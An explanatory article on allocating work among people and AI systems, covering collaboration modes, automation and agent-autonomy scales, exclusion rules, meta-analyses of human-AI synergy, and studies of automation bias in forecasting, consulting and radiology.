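# Human-only, AI-only and mixed work: when each performs best, and what fixed exclusion rules cost

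## What are the ways to divide work between people and AI?

Task allocation means deciding who or what should do each piece of work. For most of the time that engineers and psychologists have studied it, the choice was between people and fairly simple machines, for work such as holding an aircraft at a steady altitude. AI systems that write, search, calculate and operate software have made this a choice in office work too. An organisation can now give a piece of work to a person, to an AI system, or to both together. It can also rule out some of these options in advance for a whole class of work.

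Suppose a company that sells subscriptions asks a data analyst to find out why cancellations rose in the spring. The analyst agrees on the exact question with the manager, fetches the customer records, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. Each of these five steps is a subtask, meaning the smallest piece of work that someone assigns as a unit.

In human-only mode, the analyst does every step without AI. In AI-only mode, the manager types the question into an AI system, which returns a finished slide deck, and the company acts on it before any person checks it. In mixed mode, a person and AI both contribute to the same subtask. For example, the analyst writes a database query and the AI repairs it, or the AI drafts the report and the analyst rewrites half of it.

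Few jobs use one mode throughout. The analyst might talk to the manager without AI, leave the data pull to AI, share the analysis and drafting with it, and then present without it. Most people would call that job "mixed", but only two of its five steps are, so it is better to classify subtasks than whole jobs. The order of the steps also matters, since AI could fetch the data, analyse it and write the draft in one run, with the analyst reading only the final output. This is called an AI chain.

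People hand over such steps much more often for some tasks than for others. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used an AI classifier to sort 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from two weeks in April and May 2026. The person led and the AI assisted in 72% of them, while the AI worked largely by itself in 18.2%. The share in which the AI worked largely by itself was 58.7% for making slide decks, 53.3% for converting documents between formats, and 42.9% for building spreadsheets. The sample leaves out Anthropic's agent products, such as Claude Code, so it probably understates how much work AI now does alone. The figures can also overstate AI-only work, because a user who let the AI build a deck may still have checked it carefully after closing the chat, in which case the deck was not AI-only in the sense above. In 41% of conversations, users asked for the entire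 output at once, so a good deal of this work reaches AI before anyone has split it into subtasks.

### Five modes

*HAAS* (Pelechano, Mestre and colleagues, 2026) uses five modes in its simulation of software and factory work: human-only, AI-only and three kinds of mixed work. Its definitions establish who leads and, for some modes, who validates the result, but they are less specific about who can stop the work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) covers this for AI agents, which are software that plans and takes actions such as browsing the web or running code. The last column below adapts that paper's list of controls to the five modes.

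| Mode | Person's share of the work | Who leads | Who checks | Who can stop the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-only | All | The person | The person | The person |
| Copilot | More than half | The person | The person, as the work goes along | The person, who can simply decline the AI's suggestions |
| Peer | About half | Neither | No fixed checker; the person can review the AI's part | The person, by taking over the AI's part |
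| Supervised | Less than half | The AI | The person, before the result takes effect | The person, by withholding approval |
| Autonomous | None | The AI | Nobody, before use | At most someone with an off-switch |

The analyst's third step, the analysis, illustrates the scale. As a copilot, the AI completes lines of code while the analyst decides what to test. When they work as peers, the analyst looks into a price change while the AI goes through thousands of customer complaints, and they combine their findings. In supervised mode, the AI does the entire analysis and the analyst reviews it before any number enters the report. In autonomous mode, the numbers enter the report without the analyst's review.

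Supervised work counts as mixed, even when the AI did nearly all of it, because a person checks the result before anyone uses it. This classification depends on the check being real. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved design problems for agents that ask for approval, and an analyst who clicks "approve" on forty analyses in a morning has in effect made the work AI-only.

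The mode labels depend on who holds authority over the subtask, which can differ from what the column of shares suggests, although authority and share of work usually move together. Within copilot mode, Pelechano and colleagues let the AI's share grow as the person tires. For a subtask of medium complexity, the AI does 20% of the work when the person's fatigue is 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 38% when it is 0.80. The AI's share can rise to at most 55%, so an exhausted analyst could do less than half of the work and still be classed as the one who leads.

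### Where the scale comes from

The oldest scheme is a list of what machines do better and what people do better, written in 1951 by a committee of the US National Research Council that was preparing for a national air traffic control system. Engineers know it as Fitts's list. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reproduces the list, which gives machines the advantage in speed, power and consistent repetition, and people the advantage in judgment, inductive reasoning and coping with variation. Cummings passes on the criticism that it treats people and machines as substitutes. An engineer can use it to decide where to remove the person, but not to work out how the two might work on the same thing. Its entries also go out of date. The list rates machines as poor at recognising patterns, which was fair in 1951 but no longer is.

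Something very like it survives inside the five-mode framework. Before choosing a mode, Pelechano and colleagues give each subtask a score from 0 to 1 for its suitability to AI:

suitability = 0.35 × repetitiveness + 0.25 × technical depth + 0.20 × (1 − creativity) + 0.10 × (1 − ambiguity) + 0.10 × (1 − human interaction)

Interviewing stakeholders scores 0.23, analysing sensor data 0.59, documenting a software interface 0.69 and writing boilerplate code 0.76. The analyst's five steps plausibly span much the same range, with the first conversation with the manager near the bottom and the data-fetching script near the top. The weights are the authors' judgment, informed by earlier research on automation and language models, and they will become outdated as the 1951 list did.

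Levels of automation came next, in a ten-step scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto. From level 7 the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards, and by level 10 it acts without consulting or informing the person. Cummings reads the scale as mainly about who has the authority to make the final decision. That fits the lower half, but levels 5 to 7 differ in when the person can check the action, which is beforehand at level 5, during a short window at level 6, and afterwards at level 7.

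A single level of automation per system proved too coarse. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. The company's system might pull records without human involvement, run a standard analysis and report it afterwards, offer one explanation for the cancellations, and send nothing to customers until a person approves. Describing this system as "level 6 on average" would hide these differences. The model is a forerunner of dividing work into subtasks, but its four functions are general stages of handling information, whereas a subtask is whatever the organisation assigns.

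All of these scales assume that human control falls as automation rises. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects this assumption. He treats control and automation as two separate axes and wants designers to aim for high levels of both, as *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) recounts. A digital camera, for example, automates light sensing and image stabilisation, while the photographer still decides what the picture looks like. An analyst who has an AI run the same model two hundred ways and then picks through the results also combines high automation with high control, which a single scale can't represent well.

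### Scales for AI agents

Recent scales mostly still use a single dimension, but they measure something different. Feng and colleagues keep the agent's model, tools and computer the same and vary only the user's role. They illustrate all five levels with the same request, which is to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

A user acting as operator plans everything, while the agent suggests search terms and completes code. A collaborator might keep the hypotheses and data analysis, give the agent the reading and summarising, and take over the agent's part whenever it goes wrong. A consultant can comment, ask for changes and pause the agent, but may have no way to take over. An approver supplies a login when the agent gets stuck and confirms the format of the report. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. The agent's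 abilities are the same whichever role the user takes, so Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision and that a very capable agent can still run at a low level of autonomy.

The approver level fits awkwardly with the five modes because approving a step is different from checking a result. In the worked example, the user approves bullet points as a format but doesn't have to read the findings before they go into use. An organisation could truthfully say that a human approves what the agent does while running the analysis in AI-only mode.

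*Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng and colleagues' scale with an earlier one by Morris and colleagues. The two scales use "consultant" for opposite parties. In Morris and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the AI, which takes a substantive role only when a person calls on it, while in Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the user, and the agent runs the job. A policy that uses the term "consultant level" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the scale.

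The Human Agency Scale, from *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), was designed to rate how much human involvement a task needs, from H1 (none) to H5 (essential). H1 and H2 count as automation, and H3 to H5 as augmentation. *HAS-Bench* (2026) turned the same five levels into settings that fix what the human may decide and when the agent must ask. Shao and colleagues used them to label what people had actually done in chats. The same subtask can easily get a different level in each of these three uses.

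| Scale | What it orders | Has a step without AI? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitts's list | Nothing; it compares strengths | Does not apply |
| Sheridan and Verplank | Authority to decide, then the timing of the human check | Yes |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | The same, separately for four functions | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues | Authority, as the control left to the user | No |
| Human Agency Scale | Human involvement, the closest of the agent scales to share of work | No |
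| Pelechano and colleagues | Share of work in name, authority in practice; timing of the check separates the last two modes | Yes |

The right-hand column matters because every step on the agent scales, even the most human-centred, has an agent available. That is reasonable for people who build agents, but it makes the scales poor tools for judging a ban on AI, because they have no step for work without it. The scales are also starting to appear in company rules. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), for example, adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter controls as autonomy increases.

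### What experiments have covered

Researchers have tested some of these arrangements more than others. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 53 papers that report 54 experiments on human-AI teams. In 34 of the papers, one person worked with one AI. The next most common team, in seven papers, was two people with one AI. No team had both several people and several AIs. Many of the tasks were games, including the car-football game *Rocket League* and the kitchen game *Overcooked*.

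People managed others in 20 studies and advised in 4, while AI advised in 32 and managed in 2. Hughes and Habli sorted the studies by how the team worked and found five recurring types. The largest, with 18 studies, is the AI assistant, which recommends an answer before a person makes the final decision. The other four range from a person and an AI with separate jobs in a simulated kitchen to mixed groups answering quiz questions. Hughes and Habli warn that a finding about one type may not apply to another.

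Research on human-AI collaboration is mostly about one person taking advice from one AI system, and little of it tests dividing the work between them. The review's coding scheme includes "pooled" teams, in which each member contributes to the outcome without interacting with the others, but none of its 54 studies had that form. A company uses roughly this arrangement when it gives some subtasks to people and others to AI and keeps the two apart. The gap must be partly because the search took only papers with "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, up to April 2025, and a researcher who studies people and AI working separately is unlikely to call them a team. However, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which draws on a broader collection of 106 experiments, found a similar pattern. In over 95% of its human-AI systems, the person made the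 final decision after seeing the AI's input, and only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance.

### Two yardsticks

To say that a mixed mode "works" one has to say compared with what. There are two common answers. An augmentation gain means that the combination performs better than the person alone. Synergy means that it performs better than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Write H for the person's score, A for the AI's and M for the score of the two together:

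augmentation gain = M − H

synergy = M − (the larger of H and A)

Mixed work can be measured by its gain over the person alone or over whichever of the person and the AI does better alone. The two gains are equal if the person is better. If the AI is better, they differ by the AI's lead over the person, so mixed work can outperform the person alone but not the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's prediction 69%. The augmentation gain was therefore 14 percentage points, but synergy was minus 4 because the AI was more accurate alone. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, with the same kind of interface, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%, a synergy of 9 points.

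*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that when the AI is stronger, a person can achieve an augmentation gain, meaning a better result than they would get alone, by always following the AI's advice. On the hotel reviews, this would have produced a score of 73% and a gain of 18 points, more than participants gained by using their own judgment, even though the person would have added nothing. Studies often compare the combined result only with the person working alone. Of the 1,955 effect sizes that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected from newer work on generative AI, 171 came with a measurement of the AI alone.

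The easier test, whether a person does better with AI's help than without it, is still the right one where law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the decision to AI. Both tests also leave out whatever the experimenter did not measure. A score based only on accuracy, for example, doesn't count the analysts' time, so a mixed mode that gains half a point by using three people still counts as synergy.

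### Exclusion rules and autonomy caps

An exclusion rule limits the choice of mode in advance. It bars people, AI, or one mode from a class of subtasks, regardless of the individual case. There are four kinds of exclusion rule, which people tend to group under "keeping a human in the loop" or "banning AI".

- No AI at all. Only human-only mode remains. The company might forbid staff to put customer records into any AI system.
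- No AI deciding alone. Human-only and mixed modes remain. A person must sign off every figure before it leaves the department.
- No people. Only AI-only mode remains. The nightly data pull runs untouched, and nobody may correct records by hand on the way.
- No mixing. Human-only and AI-only modes remain. Either the AI or a person sorts each customer's stated reason for leaving, and the person never sees the AI's answer.

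Three of the four exclusion rules have counterparts in the rulebook of Pelechano and colleagues. It reserves the handling of safety incidents for people and the routing of automated guided vehicles for AI, and its stricter settings require human validation for work such as code review and quality inspection. The validation rule does more than bar AI from deciding alone. It specifically requires supervised mode, which excludes the other four modes, including a person working unaided. The rulebook has no ban on mixing human and AI work, though such a ban would have done no harm in the hotel review case.

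An autonomy cap is looser. It limits how far AI may act unsupervised but leaves the choice among the remaining modes open. In the same framework, a cap set at "supervised" removes only autonomous mode. A rule against AI deciding alone leaves the same modes, so the two can be indistinguishable on a given subtask. But the exclusion rule covers every subtask in its class, while the framework's cap depends on each subtask's scores. At the "moderate" setting, the cap applies when the risk score reaches 0.62 or when a second score, the autonomy budget, falls below 0.58. A routine item can therefore still go to AI alone while a risky item of the same type cannot. A cap can also restrict only AI, so it cannot exclude people or forbid mixed work.

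Caps on autonomy can apply to the agent instead of the work. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body states the highest level at which a given agent may operate. Each certificate covers one set of tools and one environment, and the developer has to renew it when either changes. They also note that levels are an imperfect measure of risk, because an approver-level agent that needs only a quick click to take an action is about as dangerous as a fully autonomous agent that takes it unasked.

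The accuracy lost to an exclusion rule is the best score available without it minus the best score it still allows. For the hotel reviews, banning AI from deciding alone lowers the best score by 4 points, from 73% to 69%. Banning all AI lowers it by 18 points, and banning mixed work doesn't change it. In the bird task, banning AI from deciding alone doesn't change the best score, but banning either all AI or mixed work lowers it by 9 points. Both tasks used the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy, and a single rule written for "image and text classification" would have covered both.

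## Does working together usually beat the better of the two alone?

In published experiments, humans and AI working together do not, on average, beat the better of the two alone, though there are many exceptions. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 into one estimate, giving more weight to the more precise results. Of the 5,126 papers their search found, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 separate comparisons.

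To qualify, a paper had to describe an original experiment in which people and AI worked together on a task, and report scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. It also had to be in English, come from a peer-reviewed outlet and give enough statistics to calculate the effect size. Requiring all three scores excludes any task that a person or an AI can't do at all without the other.

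The experiments scored performance in different ways, such as accuracy, prediction error and ratings of quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical score lies from the average). The combination averaged −0.23 relative to the better of the person alone and the AI alone, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the combination would score 2.3 points below the better of the two. This is a small loss by the usual convention, which treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

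The same combinations beat the person alone by 0.64, a substantial gain. The supplement to the preprint of *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) has two further comparisons. Combinations scored 0.30 higher on average than the AI alone, though the interval just includes zero, and 1.14 higher than the worse of the two. Combinations therefore tended to perform between their two members, closer to the better one.

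The loss of 0.23 is relative to whichever of people or AI did better alone on each task, which is known only in hindsight. On these figures, a company that doesn't know which is better and has to choose one mode for everything could reasonably choose mixed work. It would do better to measure people and AI separately first.

The 0.64 estimate is probably too high. Smaller studies reported larger gains over the person alone, a common sign that disappointing results went unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern for synergy.

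### Which combinations gain and which lose

The result depended most on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The AI was better in 249 of the 370 comparisons, and in those the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. The person was better in the other 121, and in those the combination did better than the person alone by 0.46.

The fake hotel reviews are a case of the first kind. They come from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), which reports three classification tasks with 225 participants in all. On the reviews, people working with the AI scored 69%, compared with 73% for the AI alone and 55% for people alone. Someone who followed the AI on a random 78% of the reviews and used their own judgment on the rest would also score 69%, since 0.78 × 73 + 0.22 × 55 ≈ 69. As a group, then, the participants gained no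 more from choosing when to overrule the AI than they would have from choosing at random in that proportion. If the AI and people made unrelated mistakes, at least one of them would be right on 88% of the reviews, which leaves plenty of room for better choices to raise the score.

On bird pictures, people were better than the AI, and the two together scored 9 points higher than people alone. Switching at random between the person's answers and the AI's can't produce a score above the better of the two, so these participants must have had some idea of when the AI was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI on it.

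The kind of task mattered as well. In decision tasks, where people chose from a set of options or gave a number, the combination did worse by 0.27. In creation tasks, where they produced something open-ended such as a text, it did better by 0.19. The data show that the two kinds of task differ, but the gain on creation could be zero, because it rests on only 34 comparisons and its interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48.

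Among decision tasks, the losses were in yes/no decisions and numerical estimates. Tasks with several categories to choose from made up more than half of the decision comparisons and had no loss on average.

| Comparisons | Number | Average g against the better alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 370 | −0.23 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 |
| Person better alone | 121 | +0.46 |
| Yes/no decisions | 132 | −0.53 |
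| Choice among categories | 180 | +0.11 |
| Numerical estimates | 24 | −0.81 |
| Creation | 34 | +0.19 |
| From 2020 | 68 | −0.56 |
| From 2021 | 107 | −0.47 |
| From 2022 | 130 | +0.01 |
| From 2023 | 65 | +0.11 |

These groups overlap, so the table can't show which feature causes a loss. Results also vary a lot within each group. Among decision tasks scored on accuracy, 140 of 315 comparisons (44%) had positive synergy, so knowing only that the average is negative tells a manager little about any particular task.

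### Objections to the average

*Nature Human Behaviour* published the referees' reports and the authors' replies as *Peer Review Information*. The first round, in May 2023, reviewed an earlier version that covered only 25 papers. After referees complained that this was too narrow, the authors expanded it to 74. The third referee's main objection, which still applies to the expanded version, was that an average doesn't capture the rare, costly errors people fear when they insist on checking AI in high-stakes work. The referee gave the example of software, where an error rate of 1% or even 0.1% can cripple a system.

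Suppose an AI gets 98 of 100 cases right, and one of its two mistakes is disastrous. A reviewer catches that mistake but introduces three trivial errors. Accuracy falls from 98% to 96%, which counts as negative synergy, but most organisations would still want the reviewer. The authors agreed that this matters and added a passage recommending measures that weight errors by severity. They had no such measure for the 370 comparisons, so the −0.23 result is little help in deciding whether a safety check is worth having.

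The same referee pointed out that researchers tend to study tasks on which AI does well. This affects the average of −0.23, because the AI was better alone in about two thirds of the comparisons. With an even split, the losses of 0.54 and the gains of 0.46 would average about −0.04. The result therefore depends on which tasks researchers picked, and a company's own mix of tasks could easily produce an average gain.

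The AI systems are also old. The search ended in June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release, and most of the systems were classifiers or predictive models built for one task. In 65 of the comparisons, the researchers simulated the AI's output instead of using a working AI, a method known as "Wizard of Oz".

*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappears in the studies from 2022 and 2023, which make up more than half of the data. The averages for both years are close to zero. When a referee asked about the variation between years, the authors replied that it might be a sign of slow progress.

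The supplement's other figures suggest a different explanation, that the later experiments used tasks on which the AI was weaker compared with the participants. Combinations do well on such tasks anyway. From 2020 to 2022, the combination's lead over the person alone barely changed (0.64, 0.60 and 0.58), while its difference from the AI alone rose from −0.21 to +0.82. The lead over the person alone rose only in 2023, to 0.81. If people had simply become better at using AI, both leads should have grown from 2020 to 2022.

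A different criticism is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed all 74 papers. The typical study was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants' answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with feedback.

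Synergy averaged +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, with synergy at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. This could be why explanations seemed to make no difference in the original analysis, which combined cases with and without feedback. But the +0.30 is based on 24 comparisons, and its interval includes zero. None of the experiments varied only feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. If Berger and colleagues are right, the published average is too pessimistic for an analyst who finds out every week which of the AI's answers were wrong, and about right for one who never does.

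### The 2026 update

*AutoAnalysis*, by Vaccaro and colleagues, repeats the 2024 analysis for generative AI, with results as of October 2026. AI agents search for papers, decide which qualify and extract the numbers, and the analysis reruns as new studies appear. It shares almost no studies with the 2024 paper, so it is a fairly independent test.

Across 420 papers, the combination still beat the person alone, by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, it still fell short of the better of the two, by 0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduces the shortfall to 0.20. The averages for 2022 and 2023 were near zero, and there has been no gain since. We can't conclude that performance has worsened since 2024, because the two intervals overlap widely and few researchers measure the AI alone. Those who do may be studying unusual tasks.

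The automation also adds some uncertainty. The authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90% of the first-stage screening decisions and 83% of the final decisions on which papers to include. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose data it rechecked. The analysis included only peer-reviewed work, and peer review takes time, so many of the experiments must have used models well behind those of late 2026. Better models will probably increase the number of tasks on which AI alone beats humans alone, and in that group of tasks mixed work has so far done worse than AI alone.

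Dividing the labour looks more promising. In the update, both the gain over the person and synergy were higher where people and AI handled different parts of the task. The three experiments of this kind in the 2024 sample had mixed results:

- Physical therapists gave an AI feedback on particular features of a patient, and the AI then made the assessment. It was right 93% of the time, against 87% for the AI without their feedback and 75% for the therapists alone.
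- An AI sorted the images on which it was more confident than it expected a person to be, and left the rest to people. Together they reached 84%, against 75% for the AI and 67% for people.
- An AI wrote summaries and people edited them. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's own 4.7 but worse than the 5.8 that people achieved by writing from scratch.

Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the studies without correcting for the number of tests, and they present the finding on divided labour as a hypothesis for experiments to test. The finding still fits the advice co-author Thomas Malone gave in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. Malone thinks it would be wrong to conclude that people should give up on collaboration, and that humans and AI work best together when each does what it does better than the other.

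### Same tool, different working styles

Even within one task, people use the same AI in very different ways. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) is a pilot study in which people in Berkeley, California, forecast real events. The 30 questions covered economics, business and international relations, and came from Polymarket, a market where people bet on future events. The main study had 78 participants in teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI, and fourteen had access to one of four language models. Every participant entered their own forecast.

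Ming scored the forecasts by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaging the squares and multiplying by 100, so lower scores are better. Always answering 50% scores 25, and always putting 80% on what then happens scores 4. After the sessions, Ming grouped the AI users by style. Automators adopted the model's answer with little thought, Validators used the model to check a guess they had already made, and Cyborgs reasoned back and forth with it.

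| Forecaster | Participants | Error score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Automators | 24 | 10.4 |
| Validators | 9 | 31.7 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, mean of four models | | 5.5 |
| Polymarket | | 3.5 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 13.6, hardly better than the 14.7 of those without it. But the Cyborgs did better than the best single models, which scored 4.6, while the Validators would have done better by answering 50% to everything. Reporting only the average would therefore wrongly suggest that AI made little difference.

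Ming calls the Validators the classic "human-in-the-loop", which is misleading. In supervised mode a person checks the AI's work, but the Validators had the AI check theirs, often just to confirm what they already thought. Their poor score is a reason to be cautious about asking an AI for a second opinion, but it is weak evidence about human review of AI output.

The pilot is too small to be strong evidence. The best and worst groups had nine people each, and since participants worked in teams of three, each group could represent as few as three teams. The analysis treats teammates as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Participants also weren't assigned a style, so the Cyborgs may have differed from the others to begin with. They scored much higher than the other AI users on curiosity, intellectual humility and taking other people's perspective, and somewhat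 higher on reasoning tests. Ming describes the findings as preliminary and is preparing a larger replication that will assign styles where possible.

A side experiment supports at least the account of the Automators. Thirty other participants used a model that asked questions instead of giving answers. Those who would otherwise have copied the model scored 14.9, about the same as people without AI, so the Automators' advantage in the main study probably came from copying. Users disliked this model, rating it 1 or 2 out of 10.

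A larger field experiment found a similar spread of styles among professionals. In *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) followed 244 consultants who used GPT-4 to recommend one of several brands and write a memo to the chief executive. The consultants worked for Boston Consulting Group, according to *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. The researchers analysed nearly 5,000 of the consultants' exchanges with the AI.

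Everyone had the same tool and task, and nobody received different instructions on how to work with the AI. About 60% became what the study also calls Cyborgs, who used it at every step, questioned its output and asked it to check itself. Another 27% were Self-Automators, who handed over whole stretches of work and accepted the results with few changes. The remaining 14% were Centaurs, who decided what to do and how, and used the AI only for selected subtasks.

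The Centaurs picked the right brand most often, and they and the Cyborgs wrote more persuasive memos than the Self-Automators. Some Cyborgs challenged a wrong answer from the AI but accepted it again after the AI gave a confident justification. As in the pilot, the consultants chose their own styles, so the Centaurs may already have been better at this kind of problem. The ranking also includes only people who used AI, so it can't show whether any style achieved synergy.

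Cyborgs were the most accurate group in the forecasting pilot but not among the consultants. This apparent disagreement probably arises partly because the two studies use the name differently. Ming's notes describe Cyborgs who explored what might upset a forecast while the model handled the parts that data could settle. That division of labour sounds closer to what the consulting study calls a Centaur.

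A company can't tell which style its staff have adopted from how often they accept the AI's output. Candelon and colleagues point out that a consultant who accepts the first draft unread and one who accepts the tenth after a long argument can look identical by that measure.

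## Why can a person make a stronger AI less accurate?

A person who has the last word on an AI's answer can change the score in two ways: by replacing a wrong answer with the right one, or by replacing a right answer with a wrong one. When every answer is either right or wrong,

joint accuracy = AI accuracy + share of cases the person corrects − share of cases the person spoils

When an AI is already accurate, a reviewer has few errors to fix and many right answers to change by mistake. If the AI gets 90 of 100 cases right, and a reviewer fixes five of its ten errors but wrongly overrules six of its right answers, the pair gets 89 right, one fewer than the AI alone. So on tasks where the AI alone is more accurate than the person alone, adding a reviewer can lower accuracy on average, even if the reviewer is competent and catches real mistakes.

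### Overruling correct advice

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analyses data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered exam questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was right 88.4% of the time alone, while workers who used it were right 85.1% of the time. The workers therefore replaced its right answers with wrong ones more often than they corrected its mistakes, a net loss of 3.3 percentage points.

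When these workers and GPT-4o disagreed, the workers chose the AI's answer 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. The rule chose the AI's answer in about 92% of disagreements and raised joint accuracy to 87.7%. With a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, the same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers, who could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning. So advice to "trust the AI more" would have helped workers using GPT-4o but hurt those using Llama.

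People also overrule good advice because of how following it would look to others. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers on the job platform Upwork to sort blurred pictures into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "truck". For each of 50 pictures, workers chose an answer, saw the AI's, and could switch if the two differed. Almog told all of them that the AI was right 85% of the time, and that an HR specialist would score them, with a chance of a second job at double pay. For a third of the workers, the specialist saw only their final accuracy. The rest knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

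| | Reliance private | Reliance visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pictures on which the worker switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who beat the AI's 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

The last row means that, because of visibility, about one in four of the workers who would otherwise have outperformed the AI no longer did. The visible group hadn't become choosier about when to switch. When Almog simulated cancelling 14% of the private group's switches at random, that group's gain from the AI fell to almost exactly that of the visible group.

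A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI's answer whenever they are less than 85% sure of their own. If they expect the specialist to mark them down for relying on AI, they might switch only when less than 75% sure, and they lose accuracy on pictures where they are between 75% and 85% sure. Almog had told them that the specialist would judge only their expected accuracy on the same AI-assisted task, but they were right to worry about evaluators in general. When rehired workers rated one another's records, with pay that depended on picking accurate colleagues, they penalised three extra switches to the AI slightly more than one wrong answer.

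Still, workers' concern about how they look to others explains only part of the loss. Workers whose reliance on the AI was private averaged 5.9 points below the AI, and making that reliance visible widened the gap by another 2.7 points.

In ordinary clinical work, people seem to overrule AI less often over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) follows radiologists using an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Their disagreement with it fell sharply and then levelled off. This could mean they had learned when the AI was right, or had stopped questioning it.

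### Accepting wrong advice

Someone who accepts all of the AI's advice scores exactly what the AI scores, so accepting wrong advice can't by itself make the pair less accurate than the AI. But it leaves fewer corrections to offset the correct answers that the person wrongly overrides.

The effect can be very large. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and an AI that is wrong on 30% of cases after a perfect start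 is not a typical product, so these figures are better evidence of how people respond to advice than of error rates in hospitals.

Experience better protected readers from the AI's errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, down from 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63.3% of readings both with and without AI.

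People don't always defer to AI more than to colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second radiologist reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or another radiologist. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen setting.

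### Checking less carefully

Some reviewers accept a wrong answer because it persuades them, and others because they barely check it. Eye-tracking evidence points to the second reason. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists found a median of 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI had wrongly indicated no cancer. On those scans, their eyes stopped on the cancer less often and for less time.

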